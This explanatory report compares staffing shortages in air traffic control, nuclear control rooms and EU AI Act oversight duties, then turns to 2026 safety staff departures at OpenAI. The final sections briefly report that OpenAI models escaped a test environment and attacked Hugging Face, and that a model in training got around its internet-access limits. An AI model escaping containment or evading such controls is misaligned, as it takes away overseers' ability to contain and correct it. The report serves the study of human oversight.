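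The April rules also let the DMV limit how many cars a company runs and where, how fast and in what weather they drive, without shutting down the whole service. In November 2026 the department barred Waymo from California's freeways after its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban was unrelated to the blackout, but a limit on fleet size could directly address the shortage of remote staff. To set one, the DMV would need to know how many cars those staff can support when most of the cars request help at once.

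## US air traffic in November 2025: fewer flights when controllers were short

In November 2025, US airlines cancelled thousands of flights on government orders because too few air traffic controllers were coming to work. Much of the federal government had shut down on 1 October after Congress failed to agree on funding, and controllers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, had to work without pay. Some called in sick or took second jobs. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy and FAA head Bryan Bedford announced the cuts in a *Press Conference Announcing Major Aviation Safety Actions* (2025). Duffy said the controllers who still came in were working longer hours and more days.

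### What happens at a staffing trigger

The FAA uses the term "staffing trigger" when a facility has fewer controllers than its planned minimum, according to the radio station WMAL. Controllers then adjust operations to the staff available, for example by rerouting planes or delaying flights. In *Worst weekend for air traffic controller staffing since start of shutdown*, Cooper and Tsui counted 98 triggers over the Halloween weekend.

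On 7 October, the FAA warned Nashville's airport at 1:25 p.m. that it would reduce flights from 2:30. That evening it halted them for about an hour and a half (Michigan Public, 2025). A former FAA manager says in WHYY's *Government shutdown continues to add to stress on air traffic controllers* that if a regional radar centre is short of staff, the FAA may close part of the airspace and send planes around it, as it does for thunderstorms.

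These measures mostly hold planes back before they reach the controllers who are short of time. A plane can wait safely at the gate, but a driverless car waiting for an answer may already be blocking a junction.

### From 4% to 6% and back to zero

By early November, the FAA had concluded that slowing traffic at individual airports was no longer enough, according to a letter from Bedford that Bloomberg saw. The FAA's *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) required airlines to cut domestic daytime flights at 40 busy airports, by 4% at first and by 10% a week later. The cuts never exceeded 6%.

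| November 2025 | Cut in the original plan | Cut actually required | Staffing triggers that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8th | 4% | 4% | 81, a record |
| 11th | 6% | 6% | 11 |
| 12th | 6% | 6% | 13 |
| 13th | 8% | 6% | 4 |
| 14th | 10% | 6% | 6 |
| 15th | 10% | 3% | 8 |
| 16th | 10% | 3% | 1 |
| 17th | 10% | None, from 6 a.m. | Not in the announcements |

The shutdown ended on 12 November, and the FAA froze the cuts at 6% the same day. Its replacement order, *Cancellation and Replacement of Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations* (2025), let the agency change the percentage with a notice on its website. Two days later it used such a notice to lower the cut to 3%, then watched the system over a weekend before lifting all the restrictions. Restoring service in steps let the agency stop if controller absences rose again.

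Some trigger counts changed after officials had used them. The freeze announcement, U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy & FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford Freeze* (2025), gave four triggers for 12 November, but FAA (2025) gave 13 two days later. The count for 14 November also rose, from three to six. The first figures probably covered only part of the day. The freeze still made sense, since 13 is far below 81, but triggers had risen slightly from the day before, although officials thought they had fallen by more than half. The last count in the table, one trigger on Sunday the 16th, also comes from an announcement made that day, FAA (2025). A team deciding whether to restore service should use only counts from complete days.

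The obvious explanation for the fall in triggers is that controllers returned to work because they expected to be paid. The fall doesn't show that the flight cuts worked, because a trigger measures how many controllers are present, and cancelling flights doesn't bring anyone back to work, except perhaps by making the job less exhausting.

### Did the cuts fit the staff?

The FAA used load shedding, cutting flights to a number the remaining controllers could handle. It could instead have kept the full schedule and given each controller more planes. The software company did the equivalent when its programmers doubled their output and its reviewers approved more code without comment.

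Some controllers thought the cuts were much too small. One told the Washington Examiner that they were "performative" and that he was handling the same traffic with fewer colleagues. Another said a 10% cut would take Dallas-Fort Worth from 130 arrivals an hour to 117, which he thought would make no real difference. The newspaper interviewed three serving controllers and one who had just quit (*Air traffic controllers warn flight cuts won't ease shutdown strain*, 2025), so their views may not be typical.

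Arithmetic supports them, though. Suppose two of a facility's ten controllers are absent. With a full schedule, each of the other eight has 25% more traffic. A 4% cut in flights reduces the increase to 20%, and a 10% cut reduces it to 12.5%. Only a 20% cut would bring the load back to normal. The national cut could therefore ease the load, but the facility would still need its own delays and reroutes.

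A uniform cut also cancels flights where there are enough controllers. Michael McCormick, the former FAA manager, said in Scientific American's *What FAA's Flight Reduction Plan Means for Safety and Cancellations* (2025) that Los Angeles might be fully staffed one day and still lose 4% of its flights. But he saw an advantage in a fixed percentage, because airlines can plan around it and tell passengers in advance, while a staffing trigger gives them almost no warning. The first order required airlines to finalize their cancellations seven days ahead, and the second shortened this to four.

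### What else the FAA cut, and what it protected

The FAA limited commercial space launches and re-entries, which take a lot of controllers' attention, to between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. It barred most private and charter flights from 12 of the largest airports. Facilities without enough staff could refuse to handle practice approaches or parachute jumps, to provide some services to pilots flying by sight, or to open airspace for military training.

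Unlike the other optional services, one involved the test flights that return broken navigation equipment to use. Postponing them for a week probably does little harm, but faults would accumulate if the shortage lasted. An AI team that suspends its audits to save time has the same problem.

Medical, emergency, police, firefighting and military flights were exempt from the ban on private planes. International flights were exempt from the airline cuts, although an airline could cancel some and count them towards its total. To protect smaller cities, the FAA capped the reduction for any single operating company at 15% and kept the power to reject an airline's list of cancellations. It also promised that airlines would not lose take-off and landing slots they left unused, which removed one reason to keep flying.

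### What the cuts cost, and who ignored them

Airlines cancelled more than 10,000 flights between 7 and 16 November, and Delta alone lost $200 million, according to the Associated Press article *FAA launches investigation into US airlines over flight cuts*. In *Flying on Empty*, his Senate testimony for the trade group Airlines for America, Sununu reports that cancellations and delays linked to controller shortages disrupted 2.3 million passengers in the first six days.

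Unplanned delays continued despite the planned cancellations. Airlines in Sununu's group had fewer than 1,000 delays a day from controller shortages in the previous five weeks, but about 2,600 a day in those six days. Absences also peaked then, so the delays might have been even worse with a full schedule.

The airlines soon began to ignore the order, and in practice they restored full service before the FAA allowed it. On 14 November, when the order required a 6% cut, they cancelled 2% of scheduled US departures. By Sununu's figures, full compliance meant about 875 cancellations a day, or roughly 3% of all the flights US airlines operate, because the order covered only some flights at 40 airports. On 16 November, when the order required a 3% cut, they cancelled just 0.25% of flights at those airports, fewer than on a normal day.

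The FAA could fine a large airline up to $75,000 for each flight over the limit. If the 3% cut meant about 440 cancellations, about 400 flights were over the limit that Sunday, and the maximum fines for that day would have been around $30 million. The agency opened an investigation and then closed it without fining anyone. Reuters' *FAA closes probe into airline compliance with shutdown flight cuts* reports that Bedford told senators all airlines but one had been in "substantial compliance", and that one received a warning. His assessment is hard to reconcile with the cancellation figures, and airlines may take the next order less seriously.

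### Safety or politics?

Critics suspected that the administration wanted to make the shutdown painful enough that Democrats in Congress would give in. Duffy encouraged this suspicion by warning that the cuts could reach 20% unless the shutdown ended. Michigan Public's *The FAA's air traffic reductions are taking effect. Here's what to know* (2025) points out that the choice of airports was also puzzling. The list left out Austin and Nashville, which were often short of controllers, but included Anchorage, where the FAA had reported no significant shortage.

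Officials replied that they were acting on signs of fatigue in confidential reports from pilots. Duffy also cited increases in planes flying too close together and in runway incidents. Bedford said that most national safety indicators looked no worse than before the shutdown, and that the warning signs appeared only in data for particular airports. He wanted to act before an accident, partly because a collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport had killed 67 people in January.

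The agency published its orders, the list of airports and trigger counts for some days, but not the safety reports, its analysis of each airport or the thresholds for raising and lowering the cuts. Bloomberg reported in December that the government had still not provided its full risk assessment. The Air Current reported that airline officials were also sceptical, and noted that the final order came out only 12 hours before the cuts began.

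Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, had been among the first to demand the data. After a private briefing, he told The Air Current that he largely agreed with the reasoning. His agreement is the best public evidence that safety was a real reason, because he had no political interest in defending the administration. Two days later, in the House Transportation Committee Democrats' *Letter to DOT, FAA on Flight Capacity Reduction* (2025), he and his colleagues still asked for the thresholds and the reasons for choosing 10% and those 40 airports.

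The timing doesn't show whether the cuts were made for safety or politics, because ending the shutdown would both bring controllers back and remove any political motive. The trigger counts justify some reduction in flights, but nobody outside the government can check whether 10% was the right target or why Anchorage needed it. An AI company that cuts its service could avoid much of this suspicion by publishing its thresholds before it needs them.

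### The parts that existed beforehand

The FAA could act within days because much of what it needed was already in place. Facilities had minimum staffing levels planned and standard ways to slow traffic when they fell short. Federal law gave the agency authority over the airspace and the power to impose fines. The FAA also had experience with smaller cuts. Airlines had flown about 10% less in the New York area since October 2023 because of controller shortages, and the FAA had reduced hourly arrivals at Reagan National after the January collision.

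The national percentage and the list of airports were improvised. Bedford said that he had not seen anything like it in 35 years in aviation, and that there was "no perfect science" behind the 10%. When he announced the plan, he had not yet discussed what to do about international flights. The government also had to assure airlines that it would not prosecute them as a cartel for coordinating their cancellations, and the Justice Department's letter arrived the day before the cuts began.

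The condition for ending the cuts was vague too. The order would end once the government had funding and the FAA was confident that stress had "adequately decreased". A threshold set in advance, such as fewer than ten triggers a day for three full days, would have been easier to defend. Under that rule, the FAA could have lifted the order after 15 November, so the rule would hardly have delayed the return to normal.

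### Why the shortage remained

Cancelling flights for ten days added no trained controllers. When the order ended, the FAA said that staffing matched conditions before the shutdown, but the country was already short of controllers then. Duffy estimated the shortage at 3,000 controllers earlier in the year and at 2,000 in November. *Air traffic controllers and why there aren't enough of them* (Robyn, 2025) attributes the shortage partly to limited training capacity. Between 2013 and 2023, the FAA hired only about two-thirds of the controllers its staffing model called for.

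The shutdown may have made the controller shortage worse. The controllers' union had warned that a shutdown could send hundreds of trainees home and delay their training (NATCA, 2025). At least one controller who had resigned after months of burnout told the Washington Examiner that the shutdown was the final push.

When a staff shortage lasts, the workload must stay reduced too, as in New York. Airlines there replaced some of their planes with larger ones and carried nearly as many passengers on fewer flights. This helped because controllers' work depends on the number of planes, whereas airlines are paid for passengers. The equivalent for the refund desk is to approve identical complaints as a batch.

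In May 2026 the FAA lowered its staffing target from 14,633 certified controllers to 12,563, according to Hoodline's *FAA Quietly Slashes Controller Staffing as D.C. Braces for Summer Flight Chaos* (2025). This reduced the calculated shortage by 2,070 without adding any controllers. The agency said it was using better models of each facility and new scheduling would free controllers from administrative work, which could justify a lower target. But if managers similarly lowered each facility's planned minimum, triggers would become rarer even if staffing didn't improve. A team that uses triggers should therefore record every change to them and the reason for it.

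### What an AI operator would need

To reduce its workload like this, an AI operator needs a way to control the volume of work, a measure of available staff, and someone with the authority to cut the volume when staff are short.

The control has to reduce the work that reaches people. Suppose the refund agent receives 1,000 requests a day, settles 800 itself and sends 200 to reviewers. If two of the six reviewers are away, the other four can handle 144 cases. Refusing small refunds that the agent would have paid without review doesn't reduce the reviewers' work. The company could limit requests of all kinds to 720, which turns away 280 customers, or keep accepting small ones and limit those that need review to 144, which turns away only 56. Unlike the FAA, which depended on the airlines' cooperation, the company can build the limit into its own software.

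To measure staffing, the desk could compare the number of qualified reviewers at work each morning with the number of cases expected that day. These counts don't show fatigue, which the FAA detected from pilots' reports, so the desk should also track how many planted errors its reviewers catch. It could also set a minimum staffing level below which work stops altogether, since a percentage cut doesn't determine when that should happen.

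The person in charge must be able to lower the limit the same day, even if it costs the company money. Bedford told reporters that the economic effects of the cuts were not the FAA's concern. A manager whose bonus depends on the number of refunds processed would find it hard to take that position. Carlucci and colleagues found no role with this authority in AI developers' public documents, so a company may have to create one before it can use the volume control and the staffing measure.

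## Minimum staffing rules: nuclear control rooms and the EU AI Act

The FAA's order of November 2025 cut flights by a percentage but set no minimum number of controllers below which flying had to stop. US nuclear plants have had such a minimum for qualified staff, or staffing floor, since 1983. The EU's AI Act requires competent overseers for high-risk AI systems but, with one exception, lets the companies using those systems decide how many.

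### Two senior operators and two operators

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a stuck valve let cooling water escape and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency supply. Before the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, had required only one person licensed to work the controls to be stationed there, and a senior operator, who may also direct other operators, to be at the plant or on call. After several investigations, on 11 July 1983 the NRC published minimum staffing numbers for every shift, according to its *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026).

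A plant with one running reactor needs two senior operators and two operators on site. Once the reactor is in cold shutdown, with its cooling water at about 200°F or less, one of each is enough. A separate rule requires one senior operator to stay in the control room and another licensed person to stay at the controls, unless the reactor is in cold shutdown or refuelling.

A plant that loses staff can put its reactor into cold shutdown, which requires a smaller crew. The NRC's review criteria for large reactors call for enough licensed people to fill five rotating crews, which for a single reactor means 20. Keeping four of them on shift around the clock takes 672 hours a week, or about 34 hours each. If half of them left, the other ten would each have to work 67 hours a week to keep the reactor running, but only 34 to staff it in cold shutdown.

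The 1983 numbers cover only licensed operators. Some plants had also given their operations staff firefighting and security duties, so a night crew that met the minimum might have been too small to do everything an emergency required. The NRC warned plants about this in 1991, according to its *Nuclear Power Plant Shift Staffing*. A company would make the same mistake if it counted someone who also had to answer the emergency hotline as a full-time AI reviewer.

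### What happens when someone is missing

Each plant's licence includes technical specifications, which are binding operating limits that allow for short absences. The table in NRC's *Minimum Shift Crew Composition* lets a crew work at most one person short for up to two hours, but only if the absence is unexpected and the plant acts immediately to fill the gap. If an operator falls ill at 2 a.m., the other three can keep the reactor running until 4 a.m. while a replacement drives in.

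For many equipment faults, the specifications set out steps toward a shutdown. A limiting condition for operation is a minimum requirement for running the reactor safely, such as having a working backup generator. If the plant doesn't meet it, the crew has a fixed time to carry out a listed action, often a repair. If they miss the deadline, they must usually put the reactor in a state where the requirement no longer applies. Where the specifications list no other action, the standard sequence for Westinghouse reactors gives the crew one hour to prepare, a total of seven hours to reach hot standby and a total of 37 hours to reach cold shutdown.

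Crew numbers are among the administrative rules, and no shutdown timetable applies when the two-hour allowance runs out. At 4 a.m. the plant is in breach of its licence, and the NRC can penalise the company. The lack of a timetable makes some sense, because shutting down a reactor is demanding, and starting a shutdown with three people may be riskier than waiting a little longer for the fourth. However, it leaves the hardest decision to managers who lose money whenever the reactor is off.

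The equipment rules also stop a crew from extending a deadline indefinitely through one fault after another. Suppose a condition allows 72 hours for a repair, a pump fails, and a second pump covered by the same condition fails 60 hours later. The crew repairs the first pump at hour 70. It then has until hour 96 to repair the second, because NRC's standard specifications allow at most 24 hours beyond the original deadline. A full 72 hours from the second failure would have lasted until hour 132. A similar limit could keep a series of short absences, each within its own grace period, from leaving an AI review team short of people for weeks.

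### Keeping a licence active

The NRC also regulates recent practice, because a full crew is little protection if its members have forgotten how to do the job. *Operators' Licenses* (1987), part of the online federal code (eCFR), requires a power reactor operator to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. The shifts count only if the operator holds a position that requires a licence and carries out its duties.

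An operator who misses the minimum becomes inactive. Before taking charge of the controls again, they must work 40 hours in the same position under a licensed colleague's direction, including a full plant tour and shift handovers. The company must then certify that their qualifications are current. A licence is valid only for the plant it names and ends after six years or when the operator leaves the company.

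The minimum of seven shifts is only about a ninth of a full-time quarter. An operator could work seven in the first week of January and seven in the last week of June, and remain active despite almost 24 weeks away from the controls. The regulation doesn't explain why seven shifts are enough, and the colonoscopy studies don't provide a better figure for people who review AI.

Most shifts are uneventful, so hours at the controls do little to prepare operators for an emergency. They must also complete a requalification programme, which runs in cycles of up to two years and includes a written examination and an annual operating test. Under the standard programme, they practise responding to a loss of cooling water or electrical power every year, and to rarer problems, such as control rods that won't move, every two years. They can do much of this in a simulator. If an operator fails, the NRC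 may require more training before they return to licensed work.

The NRC therefore treats a long absence as a loss of proficiency, even if the operator hasn't made a mistake. A company could do the same by having a reviewer who returns from four months' leave work alongside a colleague for a week. That would be particularly useful if the company had replaced the agent's model while she was away. Simulators that give new operators their required practice at the controls must likewise match the reactor's latest load of fuel.

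### Twenty-two minutes at Byron

On 14 October 1993, one of the two reactors at the Byron plant in Illinois was at full power and the other was shut down. The senior operator in charge of their shared control room went on a routine tour of the plant. A shift foreman, also a senior operator but not usually stationed in the control room, took over, then left to investigate an equipment problem. The room had no senior operator for about 22 minutes, and the operators at the controls did not notice until a colleague elsewhere in the plant called to speak to the senior operator who had gone on the tour.

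Both senior operators were still on duty, so the shift rota would probably have shown a full crew. Byron broke the rule on where a senior operator must be. That rule gives no grace period for leaving the control room, and the NRC recorded even a 40-second lapse as a violation.

That was one of six similar lapses from 1992 to 1994 that NRC's *Control Room Staffing Below Minimum Regulatory Requirements* (1995) describes alongside Byron. They lasted from about five seconds to five minutes. At Hope Creek in New Jersey, a supervisor thought he had handed over to a colleague, but the colleague thought the handover hadn't happened yet, and they left by different exits. The operators noticed and paged the colleague, who was back within three minutes. At the Robinson plant, an adviser without an operator's licence called the last operator back within seconds. At Shearon Harris, a trainee realised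 that both operators had left.

In those three cases, somebody in the room noticed who was missing, but at Byron nobody did, and the lapse lasted more than four times as long as any of the others. The NRC could list only lapses that someone had discovered, so others may have gone unnoticed.

A staffing minimum that nobody monitors can make people less watchful, because everyone assumes the required person is there. Plants blamed the lapses partly on poor communication and false impressions that the shift had enough staff. They responded with discipline, training, and clips or bands on security cards to remind people not to leave. These measures might have stopped the foreman at the door, but they would not have alerted the operators to his absence. A card reader that sounded an alarm when the last senior operator left would have stopped him and alerted them.

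An AI company could build this check into its software by having the agent require a qualified reviewer to be logged in and enter its fallback state a few minutes after the last one logs out. That would detect absent reviewers but not inattentive ones. Byron's operators were at their posts for all 22 minutes, so a team would still need to plant errors to find out whether the reviewers present were paying attention.

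### Staffing that depends on the reactor

The 1983 numbers suit the large water-cooled reactors that the NRC had in mind. They could be too high for a small reactor that cools itself without pumps, or too low for a design that gives its operators unusual work. Since 2005 the NRC has had a formal method for judging exemption requests. Part 53, a set of rules added to the federal code in 2026, bases staffing on the design from the start.

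eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* describes two kinds of plant. If the design relies on operators to limit an accident, the company must propose how many it needs in every mode of operation and support the number with studies of what people can actually do. If the design can limit an accident without them, the company may use operators who work under a general licence. It must still have enough of them to monitor the reactor continuously, with somebody always responsible. In both kinds of plant, operators must be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they work.

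The company must also explain how the crew can reach someone with engineering expertise when a problem falls outside their procedures and training. The NRC checks where that person is, how quickly they respond and whether they can see the state of the plant. A refund desk might have plenty of reviewers but nobody who understands why the agent has begun to behave strangely, so it should plan separately for how to reach someone who does.

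The NRC must approve a company's staffing plan, and under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* the company must then maintain the staffing the plan describes.

An earlier decision shows that evidence about the work itself, not about how many people a company can hire, can justify a smaller crew. For a reactor designed by NuScale, the NRC's staff accepted a plan without the dedicated technical adviser that other plants have on each shift. They examined a test of the proposed crew and an analysis of its tasks. They also considered that the design relied less on operators' actions, that a second senior operator was available to assist, and that the crew would have ample time to call for outside help.

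The rules for existing plants may also loosen. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026) lists a revision of the operator licence rules among the agency's plans, and *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the NRC proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. A refund agent would probably not be high-risk.

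Article 14, as adopted in 2024, mostly addresses providers, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article specifically mentions automation bias. These measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and how people use it.

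The Act sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work on the grounds that it is disproportionate, which could remove it from many of the most serious uses.

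The word "separately" is important. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 40% of false matches. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 16% of them, but if the second checker follows the first, both will confirm 40%.

The two-person rule also has a fallback that the rest of the Act lacks. If a team has only one qualified person left, it can no longer act on any match, so the work stops without a manager having to decide to stop it. But the rule doesn't limit how many matches two people may check in an hour, so a team could obey it and still approve nearly everything.

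Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the national authority without undue delay. A breach can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

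These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment to the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including hiring, credit and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. As adopted, the Act also exempted most private companies' existing systems until their design changed significantly.

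### Half the overseers leave overnight

Suppose a recruitment firm uses AI to rank job applicants, and the provider's instructions require a person to review every proposed rejection. The tool proposes 440 rejections a day. The firm has 12 trained overseers, who can each review 40 a day at ten minutes per review, for a total of 480. One Monday evening, six of them resign with immediate effect, so the firm can now review only 240 a day.

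If this happened in December 2026, the firm would breach neither article, although data protection law already restricts important decisions that software makes alone. After 2 December 2027, assuming the system is covered, whether the firm is in breach depends on what it does on Tuesday morning.

| The firm's response | Duty at stake under Article 26 | When the breach begins |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts only as many applications as six people can review | None | Never |
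| It gives untrained staff the vacant posts | Competent and trained overseers | When they start work |
| It lets 200 rejections a day go out unreviewed | Following the provider's instructions | With the first one |
| It has six people review all 440 | Necessary support for overseers | At no clear moment |

The resignations themselves break no rule, because the Act doesn't require the firm to employ a set number of overseers. The last response in the table is the most tempting for the firm and the hardest for an authority to challenge. Under it, each overseer has 73 cases a day and about five and a half minutes for each. All the overseers are still trained, and a person still approves every rejection. An authority could argue that the overseers lack the necessary support, but the firm could reply that they have become more efficient.

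The duty to suspend may not help either. As worded, it applies when using the system according to the instructions may create a risk, which fits a defective system better than a deployer with too few staff. If the instructions require a thorough review, a firm that rushes approvals is arguably not following them. It would then be breaching a different duty, which doesn't expressly require it to stop.

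Probably nobody outside the firm would find out on Tuesday. Article 26 doesn't require a deployer to report the loss of its overseers. An authority could learn of it from an inspection, a complaint or a serious incident report. Rejected applicants would struggle to complain because they cannot see how long anyone spent on their applications, even if the firm tells them that it uses AI. The logs could contain evidence of the problem, but the firm is allowed to delete them after six months unless another law requires it to keep them longer.

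Reactor operators can tell more easily when they are short of staff. If two of the four licensed people don't arrive for a shift, those present know at once that the plant is below its minimum and that the two-hour allowance doesn't cover the gap. The outgoing crew would normally have to stay. If half of the plant's operators resigned, managers could work out the same day that they had enough staff only for a cold reactor.

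Gaube and colleagues describe poorly designed oversight as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but don't have the means to do it. The six overseers would be in that position. One question the researchers think still needs an answer is what should happen when effective oversight is not possible. The Act provides no clear answer for a shortage of staff.

### Should AI oversight have a number?

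The best argument for a numerical floor is that everyone can see when a company has fallen below it. Managers at NASA could justify each cut because no single cut was obviously one too many. A fixed minimum gives employees a definite number to cite, and an inspector can check it against a rota without judging the quality of anyone's work. With a floor, a company also has to plan for the loss of staff before it happens.

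There is little direct evidence of how much the minimum staffing rule for nuclear control rooms contributes to safety. The United States has had no reactor accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979, but after that accident the industry also changed its training, procedures and control rooms. Nobody can separate the effect of the staffing numbers from the effects of those other changes.

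A fixed minimum also suits reactors better than AI. Operators add a reactor only deliberately, but an AI agent's workload can double without anyone buying new equipment, as it did for the software company's code reviewers. A rule requiring at least six overseers would have been useless there. A limit on cases per qualified reviewer would require more reviewers as the workload grew, although the right limit for simple duplicate charges would be far too high for disputed job applications.

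Flexible duties can accommodate such differences. A single staffing ratio for every AI system would probably be wrong for most of them, and companies could treat the minimum as all they needed. But under flexible duties, the deployer judges for itself whether it has enough overseers, and it saves money by deciding that it does. Others may be able to prove it wrong only after somebody has been harmed.

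Part 53 offers a better model for high-risk AI than the 1983 numbers or Article 26 alone. Under this model, the provider would test how many cases a trained person can review before the share of mistakes caught falls below an acceptable level. Its instructions would then state that limit and what to do when staffing falls short. The Act seems to allow this, since providers must describe oversight measures in their instructions and deployers must follow those instructions. But Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so a firm might dispute a strict limit.

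Providers have a commercial reason not to volunteer such limits, because a product that needs fewer overseers is cheaper to use. The NRC deals with this by approving each plan, whereas providers assess their own systems for most uses on the Act's high-risk list. Official approval would be slow for software whose provider may replace the underlying model several times a year. One compromise would let a company reduce the number of cases per reviewer at any time, but require new test results and an outsider's agreement before it raises the number.

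## Staff departures at OpenAI and the US government's AI testing centre in 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lost several senior safety staff between July and October 2026. The US government's small centre for testing AI models also lost staff that year, including two directors. When an AI developer loses safety staff, outsiders usually learn of it from journalists and seldom find out how much testing the remaining staff can still do. Nuclear plants, by contrast, must keep a minimum crew, and an inspector can check the rota to see whether they have done so.

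These people test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and advise on the safeguards it needs before release. A fault they miss can reach every company that uses the model, whereas the refund desk reviews single decisions.

### A new head of safety and faster releases

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became its head of safety systems three years later. In July 2026 he told staff he was leaving. His responsibilities included the tests for dangerous abilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

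OpenAI quickly reassigned his duties. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems. She reports to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who took on a new and larger job as vice president of research and safety. Promoting someone who already knew the work was good for continuity.

A memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, is more worrying. He wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). A faster schedule uses up oversight capacity even if nobody leaves. Suppose testing one model takes 120 person-days and a company has six evaluators, so the tests take 20 working days. If the company releases a model every 30 working days, its evaluators are busy two-thirds of the time. If it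 releases one every 20, they are always busy, and losing one evaluator stretches the tests to 24 days. Each launch then slips another four days behind schedule, unless the remaining evaluators skip a sixth of the tests.

Chen also said that safety work should be integrated with the development of new models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about launches. This is reasonable, since evaluators who see a model early have more time to find its faults. But Glaese is now responsible for research as well as safety, and after the Columbia accident, investigators wanted NASA to separate those responsibilities. Stan points out that OpenAI had already put its safety organisation under a research leader once in the previous two years.

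Other leaders left OpenAI around the same time as Heidecke. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year in the job, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). One of Axios' sources described the wider changes, which also removed the chief revenue officer, as a long-overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. There is no public evidence on whether that was true of the safety posts, but if it was, some of these changes may have improved oversight.

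### A disbanded team, or a team without its own head?

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Weeks earlier, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools.

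OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson said the team still existed and research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated her article on 18 August.

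In both accounts, senior staff are taking charge of separate areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. The accounts differ on whether these people still form a team.

It matters more for oversight who combines the specialists' results. A model might fall just below the danger thresholds for both hacking and improving other AI systems, yet be dangerous because it can do both. Each specialist could honestly report that the model had passed. Jain would have to notice the combined risk while also running the rest of safety systems. She may well have the time and help to do this, but OpenAI's statement did not cover it.

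| Post or team | What changed in 2026 | Where the duties went |
|---|---|---|
| Mission alignment team | OpenAI disbanded it | Its seven employees joined other teams |
| Head of safety systems | Heidecke left in July | Jain, who reports to Glaese |
| Head of preparedness | Scandinaro no longer held the post by 18 August | Research leaders for each area, who report to Jain |

The mission alignment team had a broader job than testing models. OpenAI created it in 2024 to promote the company's aim that advanced AI should benefit everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Gizmodo reports that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" when it closed in February, then resigned in July.

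These leadership changes are weak evidence of how many evaluators OpenAI lost. Journalists notice when a well-known leader leaves, but they would probably miss the departure of the last person who knows how to run a particular biology test, which could do more damage. To judge the company's oversight capacity, an outsider would need to know how many qualified people cover each type of risk and how many of the planned tests they finish before each launch.

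### Robinson's call for nuclear-style backups

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. He wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In October he resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that those failures grow as the models become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

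Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow, careful planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control, according to a Chinese commentary on the essay, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

In one of his examples, OpenAI strengthened its controls after the attack on Hugging Face, but a model in training still got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI had designed its monitoring system to shut the model down automatically, but the system only alerted staff, so the employees who received the alert were the backup.

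Layers of backup can reduce risk, but staff losses can remove them without anyone noticing. Suppose a developer has three independent checks, each of which misses one dangerous action in ten. Only one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three. If the person who runs one check leaves and nobody takes it over, that rises to one in 100. The change is hard to notice because dangerous actions are rare and the other two checks still catch nearly all of them. An AI developer that copied a nuclear plant's layers of backup, but not its deadlines for repairing them, could still gradually lose its checks.

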